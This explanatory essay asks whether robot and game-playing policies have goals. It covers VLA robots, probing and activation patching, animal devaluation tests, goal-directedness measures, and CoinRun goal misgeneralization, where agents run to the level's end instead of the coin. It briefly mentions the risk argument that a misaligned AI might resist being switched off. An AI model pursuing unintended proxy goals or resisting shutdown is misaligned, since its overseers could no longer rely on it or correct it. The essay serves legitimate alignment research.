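# Do robot and game-playing policies have goals, and what is misalignment if they do not?

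## What is an embodied policy, and what is meant by its goal?

An embodied policy is a learned mapping from observations to the actions of a body, such as a robot arm or a video game character. Such policies fold laundry, operate espresso machines and run through mazes. People readily describe them as having purposes, such as reaching a cup or finding a coin. This implies that the system will still go to the cup or the coin when somebody moves it, but sometimes it doesn't.

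Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, describe a robot arm that had learned from demonstrations to put alphabet soup into a basket on command. When they moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the arm put the soup on the floor. It may have been trying to put the soup in the basket and missed. It may also not have been trying to do anything, if the scene set off a stored movement that ran to its end wherever the basket was. Both explanations predict the same behaviour when the basket is in its original position.

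Such arms do not always behave this way. In the same study, an undisturbed policy on a physical arm did go to an object that the researchers had shifted by 10 to 15 centimetres.

### How a policy learns

A policy, written $\pi(a \mid o)$, is the probability of each action $a$ given an observation $o$. *Robot Learning*, a tutorial by Capuano, Pascal and colleagues (2025), describes the two main ways engineers obtain a policy.

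In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, a reward function scores each step, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward. The total is usually $G=\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. For a robot that should run along a track, the tutorial suggests a reward equal to the robot's position on the track times its speed, minus a penalty that grows as its body sinks toward the ground.

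Imitation learning uses no reward. A person steers the robot through a task, the robot records its sensor readings and the commands it received, and a network learns to reproduce those commands. Robotics relies heavily on this method because trial and error can damage real hardware, and because it is hard to write a good reward for a task like folding a T-shirt neatly. Its known weakness is that errors compound. A small mistake moves the arm into a position that no demonstrator visited, where the network's next prediction is worse. This complicates the question about the soup, since a policy might represent an end well but lack the skill to reach it from an unfamiliar position. An observer therefore learns little about the policy's goal from an arm that flails, but more from one that smoothly carries an object to the spot where its target used to stand.

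### From images to movement

Many of the robot policies in this debate are vision-language-action models (VLAs). To build one, engineers start with a vision-language model, a network that has learned from large collections of pictures and text how the two relate, and train it further to produce movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. The model's control loop runs as follows.

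1. Up to four cameras supply images, with a few earlier frames from each, and sensors supply the positions of the joints. A text prompt names the task ("peel vegetables") and the current subtask ("pick up the peeler"). The prompt can also include a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later.
2. A vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters turns all of this into internal numbers.
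3. A smaller network of 860 million parameters, the action expert, reads those numbers and turns random noise into a chunk of 50 future commands. It needs five passes to do so.
4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the loop starts again from fresh images.

Most of the company's robots execute 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second of movement, and a new chunk replaces it after 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. SmolVLA, a far smaller open model that Capuano and colleagues describe, works the same way, with ten passes. Because new images arrive two or three times a second, the policy can correct its path while moving. This is not by itself evidence that the policy has a goal, since a habit can also use visual feedback.

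The step from noise to movement uses a technique called flow matching, which Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, summarise compactly. In training, take a demonstrated chunk $x_1$ and a sample of pure noise $x_0$, and blend them in a random proportion $\tau$ between 0 and 1:

$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,x_0 + \tau\,x_1 .$$

The action expert receives the blend, the value of $\tau$ and the vision-language model's output $o$. It learns to predict the direction from the noise to the demonstration, by minimising

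$$\lVert v_\theta(x_\tau,\tau,o)-(x_1-x_0)\rVert^2 .$$

At run time there is no demonstration, so the expert starts from new noise and follows its own predictions. With five passes, each pass adds one fifth of the predicted direction. For example, if a chunk were a single number, a demonstrated movement of 2 centimetres to the right would be 2. If the noise were −0.5, the direction to learn would be 2.5, and five steps of 0.5 would lead from −0.5 to 2.

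If some demonstrators reach for an object from the left and others from the right, a network that outputs one best guess tends to average the two and move down the middle. Flow matching starts from noise, so different noise samples can end in different, equally good movements.

The training error measures only how much the policy's movements differ from the demonstrated ones. The policy will therefore learn to represent the basket as the place where the soup should end up only if this helps it predict those movements, and it may not help. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* that when all demonstrations under one instruction follow nearly the same path, two different policies can fit the data equally well. One finds the named object in the scene and moves accordingly, while the other looks up the path that goes with the instruction. More demonstrations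 of the same narrow kind do not distinguish between them.

### Reading and editing a network

If training data cannot settle which policy has formed, researchers can change the scene and watch how the policy behaves, or they can examine its internal computation. The tools for examining it are easiest to explain with a toy example. A gripper moves along a rail with a red bin at the left end and a blue bin at the right. A small network receives a camera picture and the word "red" or "blue", and moves the gripper. The network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, called activations, from the layer before and passes on a new list. The middle layer has four activations. The third is close to +1 when the word is "red" and close to −1 when it is "blue", while the other three depend on the picture.

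An experimenter who records the four numbers over many runs can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover the word from them. The probe's success shows that the information is present at that layer, but not whether later layers use it.

To find out, the experimenter can record the third number during a "red" run, then start a "blue" run and overwrite the third number with the recorded one. If the gripper now goes to the red bin, that number controls the choice. This method is called activation injection, or patching. Wulff and Cangelosi run the network once on a normal input and once on a corrupted one, such as a garbled instruction. They then copy one layer's normal activations into the corrupted run and measure how much the output changes. Grant and colleagues replace the activations at every time step of task B with ones recorded during task A.

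Steering is a gentler edit in which the experimenter adds a fixed amount to the third number in every run, without retraining anything, and the gripper drifts toward the red bin. In a real network, the experimenter usually edits a direction, meaning a pattern across hundreds or thousands of activations, rather than a single number.

The experimenter now swaps the two bins and injects the "red" value again. If the gripper moves right, where the red bin now is, the number stood for something like "the red bin", but if it moves left, the number stood for "left". These two possibilities can't be distinguished while the bins are in their usual places. If she had overwritten all four numbers, she would also have erased what the network had computed from the current picture, and a move to the left would be much weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own injections,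 which cut the action expert off from a live view of the scene.

### Four things that go by the name of goal

Much of the confusion about whether policies have goals comes from the word "goal". It can refer to the designers' intention, which for the soup arm is that soup should end up in baskets. That intention is in the designers' minds and documents.

A policy's goal can also mean the reward used in training. This reward is a formula that may match the intention behind it well or badly. A policy trained purely by imitation has no reward of its own, but rewards can still shape it indirectly. For example, π0.7 trains partly on episodes that an earlier model produced while learning from rewards.

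The word "goal" can also refer to the instruction a policy is given. When roboticists speak of goal images and goal-conditioned policies, the goal is an input, either a sentence or a picture of the desired scene, that the policy receives along with the camera images. The network may receive this input without representing what it is about. For example, the words "put the soup in the basket" might only select a habit.

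The remaining sense of "goal" is an end that the policy itself represents. In this sense, something in the policy's activations represents the soup being in the basket and affects which movements the policy produces. Only this sense is in question here. When Grant and colleagues moved the basket, the arm failed to follow it. The designers' intention, the training and the instruction had not changed, so none of them can explain the failure.

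The essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* illustrates the difference between a purpose outside a system and one inside it with two programs that play tic-tac-toe perfectly. One searches through possible continuations for a winning move, and the other looks up its move in a giant table that covers every position. They play identical games. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the searching program, which reads the rules, still plays well, while the table program keeps making lines of three. Someone presumably made the table in order to win, and a reply in the discussion under the essay agrees and adds that such a purpose "need not be internal to the AI system".

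### Three steps or six

*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay sceptical of some well-known arguments about AI risk, illustrates the same distinction with a rat that has learned to press a lever for a food pellet after hearing a certain note. An observer records in neutral terms that the note sounds and the rat takes three steps forward and lowers its paw. The observer then puts the rat six steps from the lever and sounds the note again. The rat might take three steps and paw the air, or take six and press the lever. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the essay argues that anyone who expects six steps is already treating the rat as an agent with a goal, because "walking to the lever" predicts the new behaviour and "three steps forward" does not.

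The essay then splits goal-directedness into two properties. A system has internal coherence over some range of environments if its parts work toward the same end. An ant infected with a certain parasite lacks coherence, because it forages and keeps itself alive by day but climbs a blade of grass every night, where a grazing animal may eat it. Behavioural flexibility is the ability to get around obstacles to whatever the system is directed at. A cactus has coherence without flexibility. Its spines serve to deter herbivores, but it grows them even in a greenhouse, where there are none. A system can also have flexibility without coherence, if it is very good at getting what it pursues but keeps changing what it pursues.

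These tests of prediction don't fully determine whether a system has a goal. Almost any behaviour serves some goal if the goal can be contrived enough; one could say that the tic-tac-toe table has the goal of following the table. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* excludes such cases but acknowledges that it has no theory of where to draw the line. The rat's six steps are also less conclusive than they look, because a rat with a habit of walking toward the lever until it touches it would also take six steps, without any regard for food. Psychologists therefore also use outcome devaluation, in which they make the food itself unattractive and check whether the rat stops pressing the lever.

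Robot and game-playing policies can fall anywhere on a scale between having a portable goal and running a motor program. A portable goal is a represented end that still guides behaviour when the scene, the starting point or the available means change. A motor program is a stored pattern of movement that a situation triggers and that runs regardless of the outcome. Chen and colleagues tested π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, on tasks with several objects. When they shifted the target by 10 centimetres, the arm followed it. When they swapped two objects, the arm often went for whichever one stood in the familiar place. When they did both, the arm tracked the wrong object to its shifted position in all nine trials. The arm did more than replay fixed coordinates, but its behaviour fell well short of a goal of fetching the object in the instruction. Such behaviour is context-bound,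 meaning that it works in situations close enough to those of training. A claim that a policy has a goal therefore tells us little unless it specifies which changes the behaviour has survived.

The scale matters for safety because misalignment is defined in terms of goals. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its builders or users did not intend. This definition compares the system's goals with theirs, so it doesn't apply to a system that has none. Arguments that a misaligned AI might seize power depend on goals even more, because they use the system's goals to predict behavior that nobody has yet observed, such as resisting being switched off.

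## What test would tell a goal from a motor program?

Psychologists studied this question in rats long before robot policies existed. A trained rat that presses a lever for food may press because it expects the food and wants it, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger the press. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, give two criteria for calling such an action goal-directed. The action must reflect knowledge of what it leads to, and the animal must want that result when it acts. A habit is an action that past rewards have reinforced and that no longer depends on how much the animal values its result.

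### Two tests from animal learning

Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, tested 20 rats using outcome devaluation, which makes the food itself unattractive. One lever earned a sugar pellet during one combination of light and sound, and the other lever earned the same kind of pellet during another combination. After training, the rats ate pellets freely in a different cage, and the researchers then injected half of them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. By the third day, these rats were eating far fewer pellets. When they returned to the levers, with no pellets on offer, they pressed about as much as the rats that had never become ill.

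The test depends on the levers delivering nothing. If a press still produced a pellet, the rat would learn directly that pressing now brings something nasty, and even a pure habit would fade. Without pellets, a rat has a reason to hold back only if it combines two things it learned separately, that this lever yields pellets and that pellets are bad. When Turner and Balleine later let the levers deliver pellets again, the rats with the aversion did press less, so the aversion was real.

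Contingency degradation leaves the food attractive but breaks its connection with the action. The experimenter delivers pellets as often when the rat does not press as when it does. A rat that was pressing to get pellets now gains nothing by pressing, so it presses less.

Rats with a lot of training often fail both tests, particularly if a press produced a pellet only after some time had passed. The usual explanation is that, with repetition, a direct link between the situation and the press comes to control the behavior. The pellets built this link but are not part of it, so changing their value does not affect it. When the experimenter hands out free pellets, some pellets still follow presses and continue to reinforce the link.

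Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) describe the computational version of this difference in *Predictive representations*. A model-free learner stores a number $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each situation $s$. This number estimates how much reward will follow, and the learner corrects it only by taking that action again. If pressing has $Q=1$, an illness in another cage leaves it at 1. A model-based learner stores what leads to what and works out an action's value when it has to choose. When the pellet's value in its model falls to 0, the value of pressing falls too.

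The reliability of cues matters as well as the length of training. Turner and Balleine's rats formed habits after six sessions on an irregular reward schedule, as long as each cue reliably meant that pressing its lever would be rewarded. When one cue led to pellets only half the times it appeared, rats with the aversion did press less under that cue. Robots may form habits in a similar way, since a scene that always comes with the same movement in the demonstrations is a perfectly reliable cue.

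Neither result of a devaluation test is conclusive by itself. A rat that keeps pressing may be confused, and Turner and Balleine warn that defining habits by insensitivity treats the lack of an effect as proof. They therefore checked that each cue prompted rats to press its own lever, which it did. A drop in pressing can also mislead, because any strange experience may disturb behaviour. An older experiment that Dolan and Dayan describe avoids this problem by making the outcome more valuable. Thirsty rats learned to press a lever for either water or a salt solution. When the rats later lacked salt, those that had earned the salt solution pressed more eagerly, even though the lever now delivered nothing, and a mere disturbance would be unlikely to have that effect.

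Experiments in mazes come closer to embodied policies. Suppose a rat starts in the south arm of a cross-shaped maze and turns right to find food in the east arm. If it then starts in the north arm, a rat heading for the food's location will turn left, while a rat that has learned to turn right will end up in the west arm. Dolan and Dayan report that, with experience, rats shift from heading for the location to repeating the turn. They also warn that an animal may approach something associated with food whether or not doing so gets it any food. Reaching for an object therefore doesn't by itself show that the reaching is meant to achieve a result.

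### Devaluation for machines

Schulz and Scheuber (November 2026) proposed running outcome devaluation on AI agents in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, a paper about when a machine can help decide between theories of compulsion. An agent earns rewards for responding to cues. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains for a long time. The experimenter then devalues the outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent it is now worthless, and tests both copies without feedback.

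Schulz and Scheuber add two checks. The first tests whether the agent still knows which response earns which outcome. In the second, the experimenter silences the internal pathway from cue to response. If the agent has the knowledge and silencing makes it sensitive to the outcome again, a habit was overriding that knowledge. If its knowledge is poor and silencing does not restore that sensitivity, its goal-directed control was weak to begin with. The silencing check works only if the habitual and goal-directed components are separate enough to find. They have not run the experiment. They also note that five attempts to create habits in healthy people by overtraining failed, so an overtrained agent may not become habitual either.

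A limited literature search found no devaluation test on a robot policy or a game-playing network. The search did not cover neuroscience models with simulated rats or robots, which may include such a test. Some work comes close. The simulated agent in *Habits and goals in synergy* (2023) spent 400,000 steps learning efficient habitual movements for getting past a wall. The agent in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) had no body and only chose between pressing a lever and leisure. Its designers gave it between 100 and 2,000 trials in which pressing paid half the time, then 750 trials in which pressing never paid, and measured how often it still pressed.

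Devaluation is harder to test on a robot policy than on a rat. A rat has its own likes, and an experimenter can change them while the rat is away from the lever. A policy trained purely by imitation has no reward to set to zero, and a trained policy usually learns nothing between trials. The experimenter could add "the soup has gone off" to the instruction, but this would devalue the soup only by changing the instruction, and the arm might stop only because its training included no such sentence.

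A policy that learns from rewards would allow a fairer test. In separate training that never includes the usual movement, the experimenter could lower the reward for putting soup in the basket but keep the reward for milk the same. If the arm then fetched less soup but as much milk as before in the original scene, that would be good evidence of a goal. Dolan and Dayan describe a study that used this design with people. Participants ate one of two foods until they wanted no more of it, and then made fewer of the responses that had earned that food.

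### What each kind of policy should do

The table below applies these ideas to a robot arm that has learned to put soup in a basket on command. In the first column, the experimenter moves the soup. In the second, the instruction names the milk, which is also in the scene. In the third, the arm has had separate training in which soup in the basket lost its value. In the last, an obstacle blocks the usual path, but another is open.

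| What drives the arm | Object moved | Instruction changed | Outcome devalued | Usual means blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement to a fixed place | Goes to the old place | No change | No change | Repeats the movement into the obstacle |
| Habit triggered by the scene | Follows small shifts, fails in unfamiliar scenes | No change | No change | Repeats the usual approach or stalls |
| Place retrieved from the instruction | Goes to the old place | Goes to the place that went with the new words | No change | Keeps heading for the place by the usual path |
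| Pursuit of the named object | Goes to the object | Goes to the newly named object, wherever it is | No change | Takes another route to the object |
| Pursuit of an outcome | Goes to the object | Changes course if the words ask for a different result | Stops, or acts less often | Takes another route, or gets the result by other means |

If everything is in its usual place, changing the instruction can't distinguish an arm that finds the milk from one that goes to where milk usually stands, so the experimenter has to move the milk too. Only the tests in the last two columns can show that the arm pursues an outcome rather than an object. For instance, if the soup is out of reach and an identical can is nearby, an arm whose goal is to get soup into the basket should take the other can.

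Carvalho and colleagues give a reason to group those two columns. When a route closes or a result loses its value, a model-based learner needs to change only one part of its model, whereas stored action values become wrong in many places and need relearning. Lack of skill matters most in the last column, since an arm may pursue an object and still be unable to steer around a box, so success there is more informative than failure. Robot experiments have mostly covered the left half of the table. *CALVIN-MAX* (2026), for example, tests ten policies with mid-task changes, including a revised instruction.

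### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Several researchers have tried to replace such verdicts with a number. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), based on the idea that a system pursues a goal to the extent that the goal helps predict its behavior.

To compute it, choose a candidate goal and write it as a utility function $U$, which gives each result a number. A perfect agent would get the highest possible utility, but real agents make mistakes. So for every average utility that a policy could reach, take the policy that reaches it and is otherwise as random as possible. The resulting set, $\Pi_U$, contains a model of an agent pursuing $U$ at every level of skill. Then find the member of the set that best predicts the actual policy $\pi$, and subtract how well pure chance would have predicted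 it:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid o_D)-\log\frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right].$$

Here $D$ ranges over the policy's decisions, $o_D$ is what the policy observes before decision $D$, and $|D|$ is the number of options at $D$. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats.

Take an arm that can reach left or right. One side holds the object, and the arm reaches toward it 90% of the time. Let the utility be +1 for reaching the object and −1 for missing it. The models in $\Pi_U$ then reach toward the object with probability

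$$p=\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ stands for skill. The best fit is $p=0.9$, which requires $\beta=\ln 3\approx 1.10$. The average log-probability of the arm's choices under this model is $0.9\ln 0.9+0.1\ln 0.1\approx-0.325$. Under chance it is $\ln 0.5\approx-0.693$. The difference is about 0.37 nats. An arm that reached correctly 80% of the time would score 0.19, one that always did so would score 0.69, and one that chose at random would score 0.

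Suppose the object always stands on the right, and the arm runs a motor program that goes right 90% of the time whatever it sees. This arm also reaches the object in 90% of cases, so the calculation is the same and it scores 0.37. The scores differ only when the object moves. If the object appears on a random side in each trial, an arm that follows it still scores 0.37. The motor program reaches the object only half the time, so no value of $\beta$ predicts it better than chance, and its score drops to 0.

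If the experimenter instead moves the object to the left permanently, the motor program misses 90% of the time but scores 0.37 again, because MEG gives reliable avoidance the same score as reliable pursuit. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version, which would give −0.37.

The score thus depends on the scenes used to measure it, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that interventions might separate true goals from ones that merely fit the original conditions. *Discovering Agents* is based on the same idea, and gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to reduce the flow of water through a pipe, but would not grow if the pipe were wider.

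The score also depends on what the experimenter lets the utility function refer to. If it may refer to the program's own movements, a perfectly regular motor program gets the maximum score for pursuing them, just as one could say that the tic-tac-toe table has the goal of following the table. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the experimenter define utility over other things, such as where the object ends up.

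Their measure also does not reliably distinguish an end from the means to it. They prove that if a policy's decisions affect a result only through some intermediate state, the policy scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the result. Suppose the arm affects whether there is soup in the basket only through where it puts the can. Its policy will then score at least as high for the can's position as for having soup in the basket. The last two rows of the table differ in this respect, so separating them takes a test like devaluation.

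In their experiments, an agent moved through a grid of 40 squares with a cliff and gusts of wind. Its score fell toward 0 as the researchers made more of its moves random. The score for the true goal also fell when they enlarged the target area, because hitting an easy target is little evidence of aiming. Similarly, we learn little about what a robot arm pursues by watching it drop things into a basket as wide as the table. Computing the measure requires running various policies in the environment, which is easy in a grid but hard with a physical arm.

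### Agents, devices and sparse rewards

MEG compares a goal with chance, but the rival explanation for a robot's behaviour is usually a habit. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, make that comparison directly. They describe a device by a rule from inputs to outputs and an agent by the goal it pursues. They then average over many possible devices and many possible agents and apply Bayes' rule. If both explanations start out equally likely,

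$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d},$$

where $M_g$ is the probability of the behaviour averaged over agents and $M_d$ its probability averaged over devices.

Suppose the two-sided arm reaches right ten times out of ten and the object is always on the right. If reaching the object is the only candidate goal, their formulas give this sequence a probability of 1/11 under both explanations, so the probability that the arm is an agent is one half. This is appropriate because the data fit both explanations equally well. If the object is instead on each side five times and the arm still goes right every time, the probability that it is an agent falls to 1/253. If the arm follows the object, the probability rises to 252/253, provided the devices being considered cannot detect the object. If they can, the probability is only about 0.77, because a simple rule like "reach toward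 the side with the object" explains the same movements fairly well.

Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle that moves through a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured an agent by roughly 940 to 1. When it ran in circles or followed walls, the method classified it as a device. The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" predicts its path better than saying that it "wants to avoid walls". In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then switched to a different one. The method classified it as an agent if the observer allowed agents to change goals, and as a device otherwise.

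The paper also discusses a thermostat, for which both descriptions are about equally simple. Its other example is the network that proposes moves in the go program AlphaGo. The network can play well without searching ahead, yet "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. A system may therefore count as an agent in this test even if it only reacts, and the test does not show whether the system represents a goal.

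Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, look for something easier to compute in large networks. They compare different ways of producing policies. One can choose actions at random, or one can invent a reward function and find a near-optimal policy for it. If the invented reward is sparse, meaning that only a few situations pay, a good policy should have to look further ahead. A policy's score is the ratio of its probabilities under two of these methods. For sparse rewards against random choice,

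$$G(\pi)=\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{sparse reward})}{P(\pi\mid\text{random choice})}=\frac{c}{1-c},$$

where $c$ is the probability that a classifier, trained on equal numbers of both kinds, assigns to the sparse-reward origin. If $c=0.8$, the score is 4.

In small artificial environments, the most useful feature for the classifier was whether a policy chose to stay where it was. Goal-directed policies did this less often. Xu and Rivera then retrained a language model, Llama-2-7B, on maths problems, measuring the training error on a single word fragment of each text in some versions and on every fragment in others. A classifier trained on the models' activations could tell these versions apart, and it still worked on models trained with a different set of problems.

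This shows that training leaves a recognisable trace in the activations, but the trace may have little to do with goals. The score also does not identify what a system pursues. A robot arm trained by imitation gets feedback on every command, so such a classifier might well label it less goal-directed no matter how it behaved when someone moved the soup.

### Is there a fact of the matter?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that neither behaviour nor internal states can settle objectively whether a system has a goal. Their main argument about behaviour is that the same actions fit both narrow and broad descriptions of a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after this piece, any cheese, food in general or something to eat later. Each new test rules out some descriptions and leaves others. Likewise, the soup arm's goal could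 be the soup, any red can or whatever stands closest to the basket. Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that respond to each other. Each mouse's best move then depends on the other's, and the calculations soon become unmanageable.

Some of their other cases are less troubling. They imagine a mouse in a maze without cheese, where random wandering looks the same as the best possible search. MEG gives this mouse a score of 0, which seems right, because nothing it does could be evidence that it is searching for cheese.

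They argue against looking for goals inside a system because the same goal can take a different form in every system, so a detector that works on one network may fail on the next. A goal can also depend on the surroundings. A mouse might internally search for something yellow and count as searching for cheese only because the yellow things around it are cheese. To support their argument, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to recognise the task from the networks' weights. The classifiers did no better than chance.

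That result has little bearing on the methods used on robots. Weights are a network's fixed settings, and two networks can do the same thing with very different weights. Researchers studying robot policies usually record the activations of a single network while it handles particular scenes, and they can check what they find by editing it.

Other work supports the general point that a verdict on agency depends on the observer. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) holds that one system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and questions whether agents can be separated from non-agents in the way Orseau and colleagues propose. In the example of the triangle that changed balloons, the verdict depended on what kinds of agent the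 observer had in mind.

The best reply comes from Dennett, whose work inspired most of these measures. One way to predict a system, which he calls the physical stance, is to apply the laws of physics to what it is made of. Another, the intentional stance, involves "treating it as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires. On this view, a system has a goal if the intentional stance predicts it well and other methods do worse or take far more effort, and we don't need to find a further fact about what the system really wants. Rajcic and Søgaard say they are open to using the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and apply them only where they fit, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "objective".

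Dennett's reply is enough for many purposes. The observer chooses the candidate goals, the variables and the range of scenes, but once these are fixed, the result depends on the arm. When the object's side varies at random, the motor program scores 0 no matter who measures it. But the reply does not justify predictions about scenes outside the range tested. A policy that represents a goal and one that relies on a large collection of habits can behave the same way in every scene tested and differently in the next. Predicting that difference requires knowing how the policy produces its movements.

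### Information that a policy has but does not use

Looking inside a policy brings its own risk of error, because a probe may find a goal that the policy ignores. Consider a network in which one activation, $h_1$, holds the soup's usual position, and another, $h_2$, holds its current position. The next layer computes where to reach:

$$\text{reach}=1\cdot h_1+0\cdot h_2 .$$

A probe can decode the soup's current position from $h_2$ without error even though the arm always reaches for the usual position. The probe learns its own mapping from the activations to the position, and the next layer might not use that information in the same way, or at all. Robot policies built on vision-language models are especially likely to contain unused information like this, because their earlier training led them to represent much of what is in an image, whether or not it matters for the movement.

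A policy can also contain useful information about success without fully using it, as *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) suggests. Probes recovered a signal of likely success from the activations of robot policies, even when the comparison was limited to moments from the same task and time step. Using this signal to choose among several movements proposed by π0.5 improved the robot's results at pushing a plate and on a wine-rack task, but hardly changed its results with a drawer.

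A hand-built system shows how a policy can register that an outcome has lost its value and carry on regardless. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents*, designed animated characters with separate components for habits and goals. Each possible action gets the score

$$w\,Q+(1-w)\,H,$$

where $Q$ is how well its expected result serves the goal, $H$ is the strength of the habit, and $w$ falls when the character is under stress. Suppose a habitual action has $H=0.9$ but its result is now worthless, so $Q=0$, while an alternative has $Q=0.6$ and $H=0$. With $w=0.8$, the habit scores 0.18 and the alternative 0.48, so the character drops the habit. With $w=0.4$, the habit scores 0.54 and the alternative 0.24, and the character keeps doing something that it correctly rates as useless. A probe would find the same accurate value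 in both cases. Schulz and Scheuber's silencing test is meant to expose this situation in a trained agent.

An experimenter who finds a goal with a probe therefore still has to edit that goal and see where the arm goes after the objects have moved, as in the example of the red and blue bins.

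## What do maze and platform-game agents pursue when the reward moves?

Such tests are easy to run in video games, because researchers can move a reward in thousands of levels and edit any activation of the network that controls the character. The best-known case is CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin.

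Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network on 100,000 computer-generated levels of this game. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which also ended the level. In these levels, the coin always lay at the right-hand end, beside a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the character still dodged the enemies and ran to the right-hand end, usually past the coin.

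These results first circulated in 2021 and became the standard example of goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system acts competently in a new situation, but toward an end its training was not meant to instil. The reward function was correct, since it rewarded only collecting coins. But in every training level, going right brought the same reward as going to the coin, so the reward did not favour learning one over the other.

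Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, testing their network on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that only moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. The researchers attributed the small difference to the network's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the character kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

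### Toward the wall, or just to the right?

If the character was not after the coin, it may have been heading for the wall where the coin used to be. To test this, Langosco and colleagues replaced the end wall with one the character could pass through. The character reached this wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

The network also has a second output, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses this estimate to adjust the actor, the part that chooses the moves. The critic's estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, and it hardly changed when the researchers added or removed a coin. The actor moved the character past the place where the estimate was highest. "Move right" describes the actor's behaviour better than "reach the end of the level", but it is a direction of travel rather than a result the character could achieve.

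The network may not represent the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained two helper policies to decide when an expert should take over from a CoinRun network. The helper that received the game's image called in the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was in view and never when there was none. The helper that received only the network's internal activations called in the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin in view and 13.4% without one, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues infer that the activations do not represent the coin. This is suggestive, but the activations may have contained information about the coin, and the helper may have relied on ledges because they were more useful. A probe trained to detect the coin from the activations would be a more direct test.

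### How much variety does training need?

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and that more variety reduced it further. They also trained networks on a maze game in which a mouse looks for cheese. When the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, the mouse later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a larger region around the corner, the mouse found it more often but still relied partly on position until the region was quite large.

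The 2% figure does not carry over to other games. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary training in a similar maze kept producing corner-seeking mice until the cheese was away from the corner in about 10% of levels. In another game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, putting it elsewhere in 1% of levels was enough to stop the mouse from going to the dish instead.

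In their explanation, rewards are scaled so that the best possible total in a level is at most 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in a share $\alpha$ of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most $\alpha$ on average compared with the best possible policy. If $\alpha=0.01$, the average loss is at most 0.01, so training that stops at that level of accuracy may settle on either policy.

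As a remedy, they tried choosing training levels by regret, which is the difference between the best total reward possible in level $\theta$ and what policy $\pi$ gets there:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

Regret is the gap between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. For a corner-seeking mouse, it is zero when the cheese is in the corner and large when the cheese is elsewhere, so a program that selects high-regret levels finds the ones that can correct the mouse. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods worked when only 1% of the original levels had the cheese elsewhere. When none did, they worked only if the program could edit levels in ways that moved the cheese out of the corner. In a harder game with keys and chests, one of the methods did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible reward poorly.

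Other remedies act after the original training. Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm to produce two possible reward functions from images of the new levels. A person chose one, and further training on it raised the share of coins collected to 71.70%. Trinh and colleagues let the network request help when it was uncertain, but most requests came only after the character had reached the right-hand wall. Requesting help at random moments worked better.

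### A mouse that usually finds the cheese

These remedies change what a network learns, but they do not show what kind of thing it has learned. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internal workings of one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues trained. The network has 3.5 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as a robot policy like π0.7. Its input is one small picture of the whole maze, and it has no memory, so each move depends only on the current picture.

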